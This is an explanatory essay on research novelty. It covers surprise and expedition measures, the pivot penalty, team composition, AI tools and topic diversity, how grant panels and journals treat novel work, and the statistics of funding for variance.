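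The model places every term or journal in a space whose dimensions roughly correspond to scientific fields. An item's position is a list of probabilities, one for each dimension, that add up to 1. Each item also has a salience, which is higher for popular items. The model expects scientists to combine things that are popular and close together:

expected number of papers = (sum, over dimensions, of the product of the items' probabilities) × (product of the items' saliences)

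The surprise score leaves out salience, so a combination does not count as surprising merely because its parts are obscure:

surprise = −ln(sum, over dimensions, of the product of the items' probabilities)

Suppose there are only two dimensions, neuroscience and chemistry. Two terms each have a probability of 0.9 for neuroscience and 0.1 for chemistry, and a third term has the reverse. A paper that combines the first two terms has a score of −ln(0.81 + 0.01), or 0.20. A paper that combines one of them with the third term has a score of −ln(0.09 + 0.09), or 1.71.

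To test the model, Shi and Evans fitted it to papers up to a given year and used it to score combinations from the next year. Each test compared a published combination with a random one of the same size. The model rated the published combination as more likely in 98% of tests for biomedical terms and 99% for the journals that biomedical papers cite. Telling the two apart is much easier than forecasting research, because most random combinations make no sense.

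The researchers then sorted papers from each year up to 2000 into 30 equal groups by surprise. They counted a paper as a hit if it was among the top 10% most cited in its database and year. Biomedical papers with the most surprising contents were twice as likely as a random paper to be hits, and those with the most surprising contexts were four times as likely. Nearly half of the papers that were extreme in both ways became hits. A 1997 paper on a computer system for searching protein and DNA databases was in the 97th percentile for contexts but only the 15th for contents, and it became one of the 15 most cited papers of all time.

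These ratios look much better than the 9.11% hit rate for papers with both tail novelty and high conventionality, which was less than twice the average. But those papers made up 6.7% of the total. Shi and Evans found almost no correlation between surprising contents and surprising contexts, so only about one paper in 900 would be in the top group for both. They acknowledge that the studies used different data.

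The length of reference lists could also exaggerate the results for contexts. Each additional journal multiplies the terms in the formula by another probability, so the surprise score can only rise as the list gets longer, and the formula does not adjust for this. Papers with longer lists also tend to be cited more, so some of the fourfold advantage may come from length.

### Expeditions into distant fields

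To find out who writes the surprising papers, Shi and Evans compared the authors' backgrounds in three ways. Career novelty is the surprise score for the set of journals in which one author has published, and team novelty is the same score for the whole team's journals. Expedition novelty measures how far the authors have travelled to publish the new paper:

expedition novelty = average, over the journals in which the authors have published, of (1 − **a** · **v**)

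Here **a** is the position of one of those journals, and **v** is the position of the journal that publishes the new paper. The dot product **a** · **v** multiplies the two journals' probabilities for each dimension and adds up the results.

The hit rate rose gradually with career and team novelty but faster with expedition novelty. Biomedical papers from the most distant expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits. Papers from distant expeditions did well even when their authors had conventional careers and similar backgrounds. The association was stronger in physics but absent among patents. Shi and Evans conclude that breakthroughs most often happen when scientists from one field take an unfamiliar approach to a problem in another.

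The measure does not record whether they did that. It can also exaggerate how far researchers have travelled when they publish in general journals. Suppose there are ten dimensions, and a specialist journal belongs entirely to one of them. If *Nature* belonged equally to all ten, its distance from the specialist journal would be 0.9. Cell biologists who published a paper on cell biology in *Nature* would then seem to have travelled almost as far as possible. Papers in *Nature* attract many citations whoever writes them, so the measure could reflect the journal's prestige.

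Shi and Evans partly address the journal's effect in a supplement with an earlier title, *Science and Technology Advance through Surprises Produced by Expeditions of Outsiders*. When they accounted for the publishing journal, surprising contents and contexts still helped predict hits. But this test did not include expedition novelty, the measure most likely to depend on the journal.

### The pivot penalty

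In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared each paper with its authors' earlier work. An author's pivot size is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the journals cited in the new paper and those cited in the author's papers from the previous three years. Suppose an author's earlier papers cited one journal 8 times and a second 6 times, and her new paper cites the second 3 times and a third 4 times. The similarity is (6 × 3) ÷ (10 × 5), or 0.36, so the pivot size is 0.64. For papers with several authors, the researchers averaged the authors' pivot sizes.

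Among 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015, the share that ranked in the top 5% of their field and year fell from 7.4% for the smallest pivots to 2.2% for the largest. Average citations fell too, from about 30% above the mean for the field and year to about 55% below it.

Large pivots did relatively worse at higher thresholds of success. The largest pivots' hit rate of 2.2% means that they were under-represented by 56% in the top 5% of papers, and this shortfall grew to 69% in the top 1% and 73% in the top 0.1%. If large pivots were gambles that occasionally succeeded spectacularly, the shortfall should have shrunk instead. So a funder who supports large pivots in general would get fewer hits, without a compensating number of extreme successes.

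The penalty appeared in 93.5% of 153 fields, and in most fields it grew over time. The exceptions were mainly small fields in computing and the arts, where journal citations are a poor record of what people draw on. Both younger and older researchers faced the penalty, whether or not a grant had supported their paper.

Short reference lists can't explain the penalty. Two short lists may share few journals by chance, which would make the pivot look large, and papers with short lists tend to receive fewer citations. But among papers with at least 50 references, the fitted hit rate still fell from 15.1% to 8.1% over the full range of pivot sizes. That drop of about 7 percentage points is almost the same as among papers with at least five references, where the rate fell from 9.1% to 2.2%. The relative penalty was smaller for papers with longer lists because their hit rate was higher to begin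 with.

### Is the move itself to blame?

The penalty might arise because weaker researchers move more often, but it remained when Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person. In a similar comparison in *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* (2022), one standard deviation more specialisation was associated with 25.7% more impact. Neither comparison accounts for changes in a researcher's circumstances, such as moving because her old project has failed.

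Retractions offer a better test, because they can push researchers out of a line of work. Hill and colleagues identified 13,455 retracted papers and the researchers who had cited them before the retractions, excluding the papers' own authors. They compared these researchers with similar ones who had cited other papers from the same journals and years. After the retractions, those who had cited the retracted papers made larger pivots than the comparison group, and their hit rate fell relative to that group's.

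This is the strongest evidence that moving does harm, but a retraction could also reduce a researcher's success by casting doubt on her earlier papers or forcing her to repeat months of work. People who have to leave a topic may also do worse than people who move because they have a good idea.

The COVID-19 pandemic attracted researchers to a new subject instead of driving them from an old one. It was too early to count citations to papers from 2020, so Hill and colleagues judged each paper by the share of its journal's earlier papers that had become hits. Papers that made larger pivots again tended to appear in less successful journals, whether or not they were about COVID-19. But the pattern was less consistent for COVID-19 papers, holding in 59.5% of 111 fields, compared with 89.5% of 149 fields for other papers from that year. Some of these fields had only a few dozen COVID-19 papers,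 so chance may account for part of the difference.

### Preprints and patents

Published papers leave out projects that never reach a journal. Preprints, which researchers post online before publication, include some of these projects, but not those that never produced a manuscript. Hill and colleagues followed 1.07 million preprints from 2015 to 2018. Nearly all of those with the smallest pivots were later published, compared with two-thirds of those with the largest. If the published ones had the same hit rates as papers in general, about 1.5% of the preprints with the largest pivots would become hits, compared with about 7.4% of those with the smallest. (The researchers describe the adjusted rate for large pivots as two-thirds lower than the unadjusted rate, but by their formula it is one-third lower.)

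The penalty also appears among 1.7 million US patents, with pivots measured by technology class instead of journal. Among 802,000 patents owned by listed companies, larger pivots had lower market value, estimated from how the company's share price reacted when the patent was issued. Slow or biased citation cannot explain this result because the estimate does not use citations. However, companies often decide what their inventors work on, so these pivots may have little in common with a scientist's decision to change direction.

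### Objections to the study, and what a first paper misses

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published an evaluation of an earlier version of the study. Kao and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that the evaluator praised the data and the breadth of the results. The evaluator was concerned that rewards might arrive late, that journals' preferences might have changed, that the study measured pivots by journal rather than by field, and that it had not sufficiently explored the benefits of pivoting.

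The published version addresses two of these concerns fairly well. The penalty was similar whether the researchers counted citations over two, five or ten years. In the 2001 sample, highly novel papers overtook the others among the most cited papers after about four years, so a delay of that length would have shown up in the five- and ten-year counts. The penalty also remained when the researchers replaced journals with 154 broad fields. Changing journal preferences are harder to rule out, and might help to explain why the penalty has grown.

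Least is known about the benefits of pivoting. Pivot size measures how far a paper departs from its author's work in the previous three years, so someone who moves to a new field and stays there will soon make small pivots again. The penalty may partly reflect the initial difficulty of entering a field, and results for individual papers do not show whether moving lowers the impact of a whole career. The timing of a move may also matter. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2019) found that the most productive scientists changed topics less than average in the first 12 years of their careers, but more than average later.

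Staying with the same research direction can also be a disadvantage. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) studied machine learning after 2013, when deep learning transformed the field. Researchers who kept to their earlier directions published more papers but had less impact, and the gap in impact grew gradually over the decade. The study compared people within one changing field, so it is weak evidence for moving to a distant one. But changing direction may look better when the alternative is continuing with an approach that others are abandoning.

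### Can expeditions succeed if pivots fail?

The table compares the measure that favours outsiders with the one that does not.

| | Expeditions | Pivots |
|---|---|---|
| What is compared | The journals in which the authors have published, and the journal that publishes the new paper | The journals that the new paper cites, and those that the same author cited in the previous three years |
| Definition of a hit | Top 10% of the database for that year | Top 5% of the field for that year |
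| Papers in the main comparison | Biomedicine, up to 2000 | All fields, 1970 to 2015 |
| Hit rate at the greatest distance | 3.5 times the average | 0.44 times the average |

The results for surprising contents and contexts are compatible with the pivot penalty, because surprise is measured by a paper's distance from the rest of the literature, while a pivot is measured by its distance from the author's past work. A researcher can write a surprising paper without leaving their own field, or an ordinary one after entering a new field. This difference does not reconcile the expedition results with the pivot penalty, because those results also depend on where the authors have worked before.

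Expeditions and pivots can still differ. Suppose a physicist applies a method she has used for years to a problem in cell biology and publishes the result in a biology journal. If she mostly cites the physics papers she always cites, she has made a distant expedition but a small pivot. If she learns a new literature and builds her paper on it, she has made a large pivot. Perhaps outsiders succeed when they bring their own expertise to a new audience and struggle when they stop relying on it. This would reconcile the two findings, but neither study tested it by measuring both kinds of distance in the same papers.

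Another possible reason is that only the pivot study adjusted for field. Suppose 15% of molecular biology papers and 5% of nursing papers are in the top tenth of all biomedical papers. If nursing researchers move into molecular biology and 12% of their papers there reach the top tenth, they do worse than molecular biologists (15%) but better than biomedical researchers overall (10%). Shi and Evans would count this as a success, while Hill and colleagues would count it as a failure. General journals could inflate the results for expeditions in a similar way.

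Large pivots may also fail because they lack a conventional core. Hill and colleagues found that they often had tail novelty but low conventionality, whereas papers that combine tail novelty with high conventionality have the highest hit rate. But this can explain only part of the penalty. In Uzzi and colleagues' study, papers with tail novelty but low conventionality had a hit rate of 5.33%, about the average, so a lack of conventionality would not by itself reduce the rate to 2.2%. When Hill and colleagues included novelty, conventionality and pivot size in the same regressions, a substantial penalty remained.

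A researcher deciding whether to move has reason to give the pivot study more weight, because it compares papers within fields and within careers, and the retractions provide some evidence about cause and effect. Shi and Evans call for experiments to establish whether expeditions cause advances. Their results are more useful to someone choosing which published papers to read, since a paper by outsiders in a distant journal has already passed that journal's peer review.

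### Do co-authors who know the field help?

A team can combine two fields without anyone having to leave their own. Uzzi and colleagues found that 49.7% of papers by three or more authors had tail novelty, compared with 36.1% of papers by one author. Some of this gap may reflect differences between fields, since large teams are more common in some than in others. Novelty may also decline once teams grow beyond a certain size. Pelletier and Wirtz (2023), in *Sails and Anchors*, cite research that finds large teams more cautious and more inclined to build on existing work, although the best size varies by discipline.

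Adding people does not remove the pivot penalty. Hill and colleagues found that larger teams and teams with new co-authors had more impact, but in each case larger pivots still did worse. They split papers by the number of new co-authors, not by whether those co-authors already knew the field the others were entering. A team's average pivot size can also hide differences between its members. If one newcomer has a pivot size of 0.95 and four specialists have pivot sizes of 0.3, the team's average is only 0.43. The lowest hit rates therefore come from teams in which nearly everyone made a large pivot, and they provide little evidence about a single newcomer among specialists.

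*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) provides more direct evidence on contacts in the new field, using applications to doctoral programmes. An average move away from an applicant's earlier field lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15%. The estimated penalty was 74% smaller for applicants with a recommender in the new field. This difference was not statistically significant on the main measure of distance, but it was on two alternative measures. A recommender may reassure an admissions committee without improving the applicant's research, so this evidence applies only indirectly to papers.

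Pelletier and Wirtz studied the mix of people in biomedical teams, using the content of members' past papers to distinguish exploratory scientists, who had worked on many subjects, from specialists. Greater distance between members' past work was consistently associated with more distant combinations. Having more exploratory members helped novelty and citations only up to a point. The teams that made the most distant combinations, and whose papers most disrupted earlier work, had substantial numbers of both exploratory scientists and specialists. Pelletier and Wirtz suggest that specialists question the exploratory scientists' ideas and fit them into a field's existing knowledge, but publication records cannot show whether the teams divided the work this way.

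Large research facilities such as particle accelerators provide a clearer case of outsiders working with insiders. Visiting scientists bring the research question, and the facility's staff know what the equipment can do. *Co-leading Teams Drive Scientific Novelty in Large-scale Research Infrastructures* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classified 273,109 papers from 76 facilities by the role of the staff. Papers were more novel when staff were co-authors, and more novel still when staff co-led the work. Teams with a fairly even balance of visitors and staff produced the most novel papers.

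Newcomers' papers were more novel when staff took part, but experienced visitors' papers were more novel only when staff helped to lead. Zhang and colleagues suggest that visitors gradually learn what the staff know about the equipment and then need them more as intellectual partners. Staff may also choose to join projects that already look original, which would explain part of this pattern.

### AI tools and the range of research

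AI tools could make unusual combinations easier by giving researchers access to methods from outside their own field. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) compared papers that used AI with papers that didn't, in a sample of more than a million. They called a paper creative if it was both novel and highly cited. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to be in the top tenth for creativity, depending on the measure.

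The kind of novelty depended on how researchers used AI. Papers that applied existing AI models as tools stood out more for novel combinations than for new phrases. Papers that adapted a model to a problem in the researchers' own field did better at introducing new phrases and had the highest impact.

Some of the first group's novelty may come from how it is measured. A biologist who uses a neural network will usually cite the machine learning paper that introduced it, which creates unusual pairs with her biology references even if her question is routine. We can also learn little about large language models from the study's long-run results, because only papers from about 2015 or earlier could have accumulated ten years of citations.

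AI may also narrow the range of topics that scientists study. Ding and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Hao and others, which found that AI adoption reduced the diversity of topics across science, although scientists who used AI published more papers, received more citations and took on leadership roles earlier. According to FQxI's *Risky Business*, the study covered 41 million papers, and scientists who used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who did not.

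These findings are compatible because one concerns individual papers and the other concerns science as a whole. Suppose 100 biologists work on 50 topics, and an AI method works well on only the 10 topics with plenty of data. If all 100 adopt the method and move to those 10 topics, each paper may combine biology with machine learning in a way that counts as novel, but the other 40 topics will have no researchers left. Neither study establishes that AI caused the differences, because scientists who adopt new tools early may already be more productive or work in faster-growing fields.

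AI systems that suggest research ideas may have a similar tendency. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* describes a system that draws on pairs of established concepts, each of which had to occur at least nine times in the literature. Its developers acknowledge that such methods favour topics that researchers already discuss often and may miss promising emerging ones. Shi and Evans instead propose using their model to find promising combinations that scientists would be unlikely to try because of the boundaries between fields. The model can easily find improbable combinations, but someone still has to work out which ones to pursue.

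## Do reviewers and funders turn novel work away?

Grant reviewers tend to turn novel work away, but journal editors may not. In a field experiment, medical researchers gave lower scores to the most novel proposals. Scientists with a record of novel work have also won fewer grants in Switzerland and from the European Research Council. However, editors at 49 journals in the life and physical sciences accepted manuscripts with atypical combinations more often than other manuscripts.

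A lower success rate for novel proposals could mean that reviewers dislike novelty, that they correctly expect novel projects to fail more often, or that the novel proposals they see are weaker in other respects, such as clarity or planning. Most of the studies can't fully separate these explanations, so a lower success rate alone does not prove prejudice.

### An experiment with medical grant proposals

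Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran their experiment inside a real funding competition for research on hormone-related disease at a US medical school. Scientists submitted 150 short, single-author proposals. The researchers recruited 142 of the school's faculty as reviewers, about a third of whom had published on the disease. Each reviewer scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for their likely impact. Reviewers worked alone and did not know who had written the proposals, so reputation and friendship should have had little influence.

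The researchers measured each proposal's novelty by the share of its pairs of subject terms that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of the biomedical literature. A trained librarian assigned the terms from the US National Library of Medicine's standard list. A proposal with 12 terms, about the average, has 66 pairs, so if 6 of them were new, the share would be 9%. The researchers ranked the proposals by this share. They also compared each proposal's terms with those of the reviewer's publications to see how close the reviewer was to the topic.

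Reviewers who were closer to a topic gave lower scores, with a gap of about one point between the closest and the most distant. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that closeness itself made reviewers harsher. The scores changed steadily with distance, which counts against rivalry as the reason, since rivalry should have affected the closest reviewers most. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more flaws. They also mention contrary evidence from a study of the US National Institutes of Health, where proposals citing members of the review committee were more likely to win funding. But those reviewers knew who the applicants were and discussed the proposals together.

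Novel proposals also received lower scores. After adjustments for subject, the author's record and features such as length, the most novel proposal would score about 2.7 points lower than the least novel one. Nearly all the penalty fell on the most novel fifth. Among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty went with higher scores. An earlier version, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), described a uniform penalty that grew with novelty. A policy brief from the Research Council of Norway still quotes that description but attributes it to the 2016 article, which does not support it.

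The result for novelty is much less secure than the one for closeness, because nobody can assign novelty to proposals at random. Of the 2,130 scores, the adjusted estimate uses only the 689 given to proposals from within the university. At about 14 reviewers per proposal, those scores cover roughly 49 proposals, so the most novel fifth may contain only about ten. The estimate also depends heavily on the adjustments. The simple correlation between novelty and score was −0.03, which corresponds to a difference of only about 0.3 points between the least and most novel proposals.

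Boudreau and colleagues argue that other differences between proposals could have had little effect on scores, because their adjustments explain almost as much of the variation as a separate adjustment for every proposal would. But they adjusted for individual subject terms as well as the applicants' records and the proposals' format. With only 49 proposals, that many adjustments could account for most of the differences whether or not they captured quality. Weaker writing or planning therefore remains a possible explanation.

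The researchers favour the view that reviewers misjudge ideas outside the established approach. They acknowledge that novel projects may have worse prospects on average, and the experiment did not follow the projects to find out. Reviewers disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others. If some had seen a chance of exceptional success while others saw only a likely failure, the scores should have been more spread out.

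The experiment found no significant interaction between novelty and reviewers' distance from the topic, though Pelletier and Wirtz cite it as evidence that the penalty for novelty grows with that distance.

### Manuscripts submitted to 49 journals

Famous rejections are poor evidence of how journals treat novel work. *Nature* turned down Enrico Fermi's paper on the weak interaction, one of the fundamental forces, as "too removed from reality", but nobody collects the novel papers that journals were right to reject. For *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) instead obtained the review files for 27,323 manuscripts. About three-quarters had gone to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports*, and the rest to 47 physics journals. The researchers measured novelty and conventionality with the z-scores of Uzzi and colleagues, and compared manuscripts within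 the same journal.

The average acceptance rate was 32%, and the rate for the most novel fifth of manuscripts was 5.9 percentage points higher than for the least novel fifth. The gap between the most and least conventional fifths was larger, at 19.9 points. The table compares the most and least novel fifths at each stage.

| Stage | All journals with data | *Cell* |
|---|---|---|
| Editor sends the manuscript to reviewers | 5.6 points more often | 14.5 points more often |
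| Reviewer makes a positive recommendation | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Editor accepts, given similar recommendations | 7.0 points more often | 18.1 points more often |

The preference for novelty came mainly from editors. Reviewers were roughly neutral overall, though those at the physics journals recommended the most novel manuscripts 5.8 percentage points more often. Reviewers disagreed with each other no more about novel manuscripts than about others. Novel manuscripts should have received less favourable recommendations if reviewers disliked novelty or if these manuscripts were generally weaker. A justified expectation of failure matters less at this stage, because most projects that produce nothing end before anyone writes a manuscript.

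Editors were less keen on breadth. Acceptance rates were 4.6 points lower for each standard deviation increase in the number of different journals a manuscript cited, relative to the length of its reference list. The study accounted for breadth separately, which is useful because in physics the atypicality measure overlaps heavily with interdisciplinarity. Editors seem to have liked manuscripts with some unusual combinations, as long as the rest was familiar and the references did not range too widely.

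The study's main weakness is that it leaves out many rejected manuscripts. The researchers calculated novelty from published reference lists, so they could include a rejected manuscript only if another journal published it and they could find the published version. For *Cell*, they could not trace 46% of rejected manuscripts, compared with 5% of accepted ones. Of 44,350 physics manuscripts submitted in 2018, only 6,785 were usable.

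This could make a journal appear to favor novel work when it doesn't. Suppose a journal receives 100 novel and 100 conventional manuscripts and accepts 20 of each. If other journals later publish 37 of the rejected novel manuscripts and 49 of the rejected conventional ones, the recorded acceptance rates will be 20 out of 57 (35%) and 20 out of 69 (29%). That gap is about as large as the one in the study, even though the journal accepted both groups at the same rate.

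We don't know whether rejected novel manuscripts disappear this often. Hill and colleagues found that preprints with large pivots were less likely to be published, but a large pivot is not the same as a novel paper. Teplitskiy and colleagues checked their results on *Cell* manuscripts for which they had the original submission. This accounts for references that changed during review, but seems to cover only manuscripts that some journal eventually published. Missing manuscripts are less likely to explain the much larger advantage at *Cell*, so the study is fairly good evidence that *Cell*'s editors favoured novelty and weaker evidence that journals in general do.

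Authors also choose where to submit, and may send only their best novel work to a journal like *Cell* and the rest to less selective ones. This could help to explain why Wang and colleagues found highly novel papers in journals with lower impact factors. The two studies also measured different things, as Wang and colleagues looked at new combinations and the other study looked at atypical ones.

Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, tracked accepted and rejected manuscripts at three elite medical journals and concluded that editors and reviewers generally made good decisions. But a journal with a good average record could still misjudge the few highly novel papers.

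### Why a panel might reject the proposal and a journal accept the paper

Grant reviewers and journal reviewers are often the same people, so it would be odd if they disliked novelty in only one role. Teplitskiy and colleagues point to a model by Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom that explains how unbiased reviewers could be harder on novelty in grant proposals than in manuscripts. A finding is surprising only if people thought it unlikely beforehand. An applicant with a surprising idea therefore has to persuade doubtful reviewers without the results that a manuscript would contain.

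Suppose a conventional project has an 80% chance of working and would be worth 1 unit if it did, while a novel project has a 10% chance and would be worth 5. The expected values are 0.8 and 0.5, so a panel that wants the best average return funds the conventional project, even if it has no dislike of novelty. But if both projects go ahead and succeed, a journal will prefer the novel result because it is worth five times as much.

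The model makes the second explanation, a justified expectation of failure, more plausible for grants, but it does not show that real panels estimate the chances correctly. A panel that put the novel project's chance of success at 10% when it was really 20% would also reject it, but mistakenly, because the expected value would be 1.

### Interdisciplinary proposals in Australia

Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, had data on all 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014. The scheme covers nearly every kind of basic research in one national competition. Applicants chose from 1,238 field codes and stated what percentage of the project belonged to each. The researchers arranged the fields in a tree, with related fields on neighbouring branches, and adapted ecologists' measure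 of species diversity to score each project. The score runs from 0 for a project in one field to 1 for an even mix of very distant fields.

Success rates fell steadily as this score rose. The fitted chance of funding was about 20% for a proposal in a single field and about 15% for one with the maximum score. The decline remained after the researchers accounted for the main field, number of investigators and type of university. It also appeared within most fields, so differences in success rates between fields do not fully explain it.

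Any of the three explanations could account for this. Bammer, in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, argues that reviewers from a single discipline may be ill-equipped to judge how a project will combine disciplines. But in the medical school experiment, reviewers further from a topic were more generous, so a lack of expertise would not necessarily lower the scores. That experiment covered only distances within medicine, however, and reviewers might react differently to a proposal that joins biology and art. Another possibility is that an interdisciplinary proposal goes to a specialist from each field, and each finds the flaws in one part of it.

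Panels could also be right to expect less from interdisciplinary proposals. Leahey and colleagues found that scientists who did more interdisciplinary work published fewer papers, and Bromham and colleagues note that it takes time to build collaborations and a common language. Bromham and colleagues had no independent measure of the proposals' quality and do not determine the cause. Their score measures the distance between fields, not whether anyone has combined them before, so the result applies to interdisciplinarity and only indirectly to novelty.

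### Applicants with a record of novel work

The other grant studies measure the novelty of the applicant's past work instead of the proposal's novelty. Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2021), in *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?*, examined 255 applications made between 2008 and 2012 to Sinergia, a Swiss programme for teams pursuing breakthroughs. They called a scientist novel if, in the previous three years, she had published a paper that cited a new combination of journals, and at least 20 later papers reused that combination within five years.

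The programme funded 45% of all applications. The published percentages imply that about 35 applications had a novel scientist as the lead applicant, and that about 10 of these (29%) won funding, compared with 47% of the rest. Adjusting for the applicants' publications, citations, past funding and other features widened the gap to 31 percentage points. Applications with a novel lead also scored 0.7 points lower on a six-point scale, though this difference was only just statistically significant. Having a few novel scientists on the team did not hurt an application, and the penalty was clearest when they made up more than two-thirds of the team.

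Unlike the reviewers in the medical school experiment, these reviewers knew who the applicants were. Their lower scores could reflect doubts about the applicants' past work, but the study did not measure how novel the proposals were. Slow recognition can't explain the whole penalty, because the penalty remained among applicants with similar citations. The reuse requirement means that other researchers took up these applicants' combinations, which makes it harder to argue that the reviewers had correctly identified people with unproductive ideas. But the reviewers could not have known that, and reuse of a past combination is weak evidence about a new project. With about 35 novel leads, a few different decisions would have changed the result considerably.

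There is similar evidence from France, where, according to Ayoubi and colleagues, a 2018 study found lower success rates for interdisciplinary and unconventional research.

Funders that ask for risky projects may still turn novel researchers away. The European Commission set up the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 to support high-risk, high-gain research. In *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025) used the novelty of applicants' publications as a proxy for their willingness to take risks, and found that those with a history of highly novel work were less likely to win ERC grants. The same was true among applicants who had already written highly cited papers, which suggests that the novel applicants weren't simply weaker scientists, although their proposals could still have been weaker.

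Veugelers served on the ERC's Scientific Council from 2013 to 2018. Science|Business, a news service on research policy, reports that the study also describes panels so overwhelmed with proposals that they took shortcuts. This would be a different problem from dislike of novelty, because unfamiliar work takes longer to understand and a hurried reviewer may rely on whatever is easiest to judge.

A viewpoint in Science|Business defends the panels by pointing out that ERC grantees write many of the most highly cited papers and that some have won Nobel Prizes. This is good evidence that the panels choose able people, but answering the criticism would require comparing the grantees with the novel applicants whom the panels rejected, rather than with researchers in general.

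### Could a study separate dislike from good judgement?

If panels do favour conventional work, they may be right to. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025) observe in *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* that progress typically comes through incremental improvements to existing approaches. A study has to compare reviewers' scores with what the projects later achieve to find out whether reviewers score novel projects too low.

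Suppose a funder supports 50 novel and 50 conventional proposals that all received the same score. If the novel projects turn out better, the reviewers were demanding more of them. If the two groups do equally well, weaker prospects probably justified the lower scores that novel proposals receive on average. The result could depend on how success is measured, because the novel group might have the same average but more exceptional successes. It could also depend on when success is measured, because highly novel papers tend to gain recognition slowly.

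This comparison doesn't work for rejected proposals if nobody carries them out. A funder could get around this by choosing at random among proposals near the threshold and following both the winners and the losers. Ayoubi and colleagues note that several funders already use lotteries among eligible proposals, though to make decisions less risk-averse. But a lottery near the threshold would provide no evidence about novel proposals that reviewers scored far below it.

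Another problem is telling reviewers' dislike of an idea apart from weaknesses in the proposal. Reviewers could score the idea, the plan and the writing separately, although a reviewer who dislikes an idea may also find more fault with the plan. Ideally, they would see versions of the same proposal that differed only in novelty, but Boudreau and colleagues point out that changing a proposal's novelty always changes something else.

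### Where does novel work get lost?

The Swiss evidence does not suggest that novel scientists are too discouraged to apply. They made up 17% of applicants to Sinergia but only 5% of other active scientists in Switzerland. Much of this difference is because applicants are more senior and publish more. Among otherwise similar scientists, novel ones were still about 15% more likely to apply, although only about 2% of scientists applied in a given year.

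More novel work seems to be lost when funding panels choose among proposals than when journals review manuscripts. Boudreau and colleagues cite an estimate that applicants abandon between a third and a half of rejected proposals, along with the research behind them. A rejected manuscript describes work that is already done, and its authors can send it to another journal.

Journals can still slow novel work down. Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022), an essay about a study of 700,000 publications, reports that more novel papers spent longer in the publication process. Reviewers may have resisted these papers, or unfamiliar work may just have needed more checking and revision. Leahey and colleagues found no such delay for interdisciplinary papers, though in a much smaller sample.

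Rejection may also affect what scientists choose to do next. In the ERC study, early-career researchers who won grants later did riskier work than applicants who reached the second stage and lost. Part of this gap arose because the unsuccessful applicants cut back on risky research. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that these applicants had learned that panels do not reward risk. If so, some novel projects are abandoned before anyone writes a proposal, and they would not show up in a study of applications.

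## When is it worth paying for variance, and how is it done?

Funding for variance means choosing projects for their chance of an exceptional result and accepting more failures. It makes sense when a programme's best result is worth far more than the rest and somebody can recognise it, or when the funder can stop failing projects cheaply and extend successful ones. If the programme's value is the sum of what its projects achieve, extra variance adds nothing. The most encouraging evidence for a particular scheme comes from a US programme that gives outstanding biologists long grants and lets them change direction. Trials of funding lotteries, and of awards that need only one reviewer's support, have mostly examined who wins, not what the winners discover.

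### One project or the best of ten

If ten groups each measure the pollution in a different river, every result is useful, and the programme's value is the sum of the ten. A risk-neutral funder, who values a gamble at its average payoff, should then choose the projects with the highest average value and ignore the variance. But if ten groups each try to design a cheaper battery, manufacturers will adopt only the best design.

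Suppose a funder can choose between safe projects, whose values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and risky projects with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 4. If only the best of *n* independent projects counts, its expected value is:

expected best of *n* = mean + standard deviation × *m*(*n*)

Here *m*(*n*) is the expected value of the highest of *n* draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100.

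| | Safe projects | Risky projects |
|---|---|---|
| One project | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Best of 2 | 11.1 | 11.3 |
| Best of 10 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| Best of 100 | 15.0 | 19.0 |

The safe project is better if the funder supports only one project, but risky projects are slightly better if it supports two and much better if it supports ten.

These figures assume that the projects succeed or fail independently. If the values of any two risky projects had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because all ten relied on the same untested idea, the expected value of the best project would fall from 15.2 to 13.4, which is hardly better than the best of ten independent safe projects.

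A funder with money for one project may still prefer a risky one if other people's results already exist. Suppose the best battery so far has a value of 13, and a new design is useful only if it beats that. A safe project would rarely beat 13, so it would improve on the best battery by only 0.06 on average. A risky project would improve on it by 0.33 on average, even though its average value is lower.

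Published estimates for papers from 2001 suggest that if an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of being a hit, a highly novel one has about a 1.56% chance. If novelty itself caused the difference, a funder supporting 100 independent projects that each lead to a paper would have a 79% (1 − 0.9844¹⁰⁰) chance of at least one hit with highly novel projects, compared with 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) with ordinary ones. The funder could also reach 79% by supporting 156 ordinary projects. Novel projects are therefore the better choice for getting a hit only if they cost less than 1.56 times as much per published paper, including the money spent on projects that never produce a paper.

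Unfamiliar work doesn't always bring useful variance. Hill and colleagues found that the higher the threshold for success, the further large pivots fell behind other papers. If pivoting itself causes this, a funder who paid for large pivots would get worse results on average without getting more exceptional ones.

### Recognising the best project

The table gives the value of the best project, but a funder who has to choose one project to continue may not know which that is. It has to rely on a signal, such as reviewers' scores, early data or citations. Suppose the signal has a correlation of *r* with the projects' true values, where 0 means that it carries no information and 1 means that it is perfect. The highest of ten signals is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A project's expected true value rises by *r* standard deviations for each standard deviation of the signal,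 so:

expected value of the pick = mean + *r* × standard deviation × 1.54
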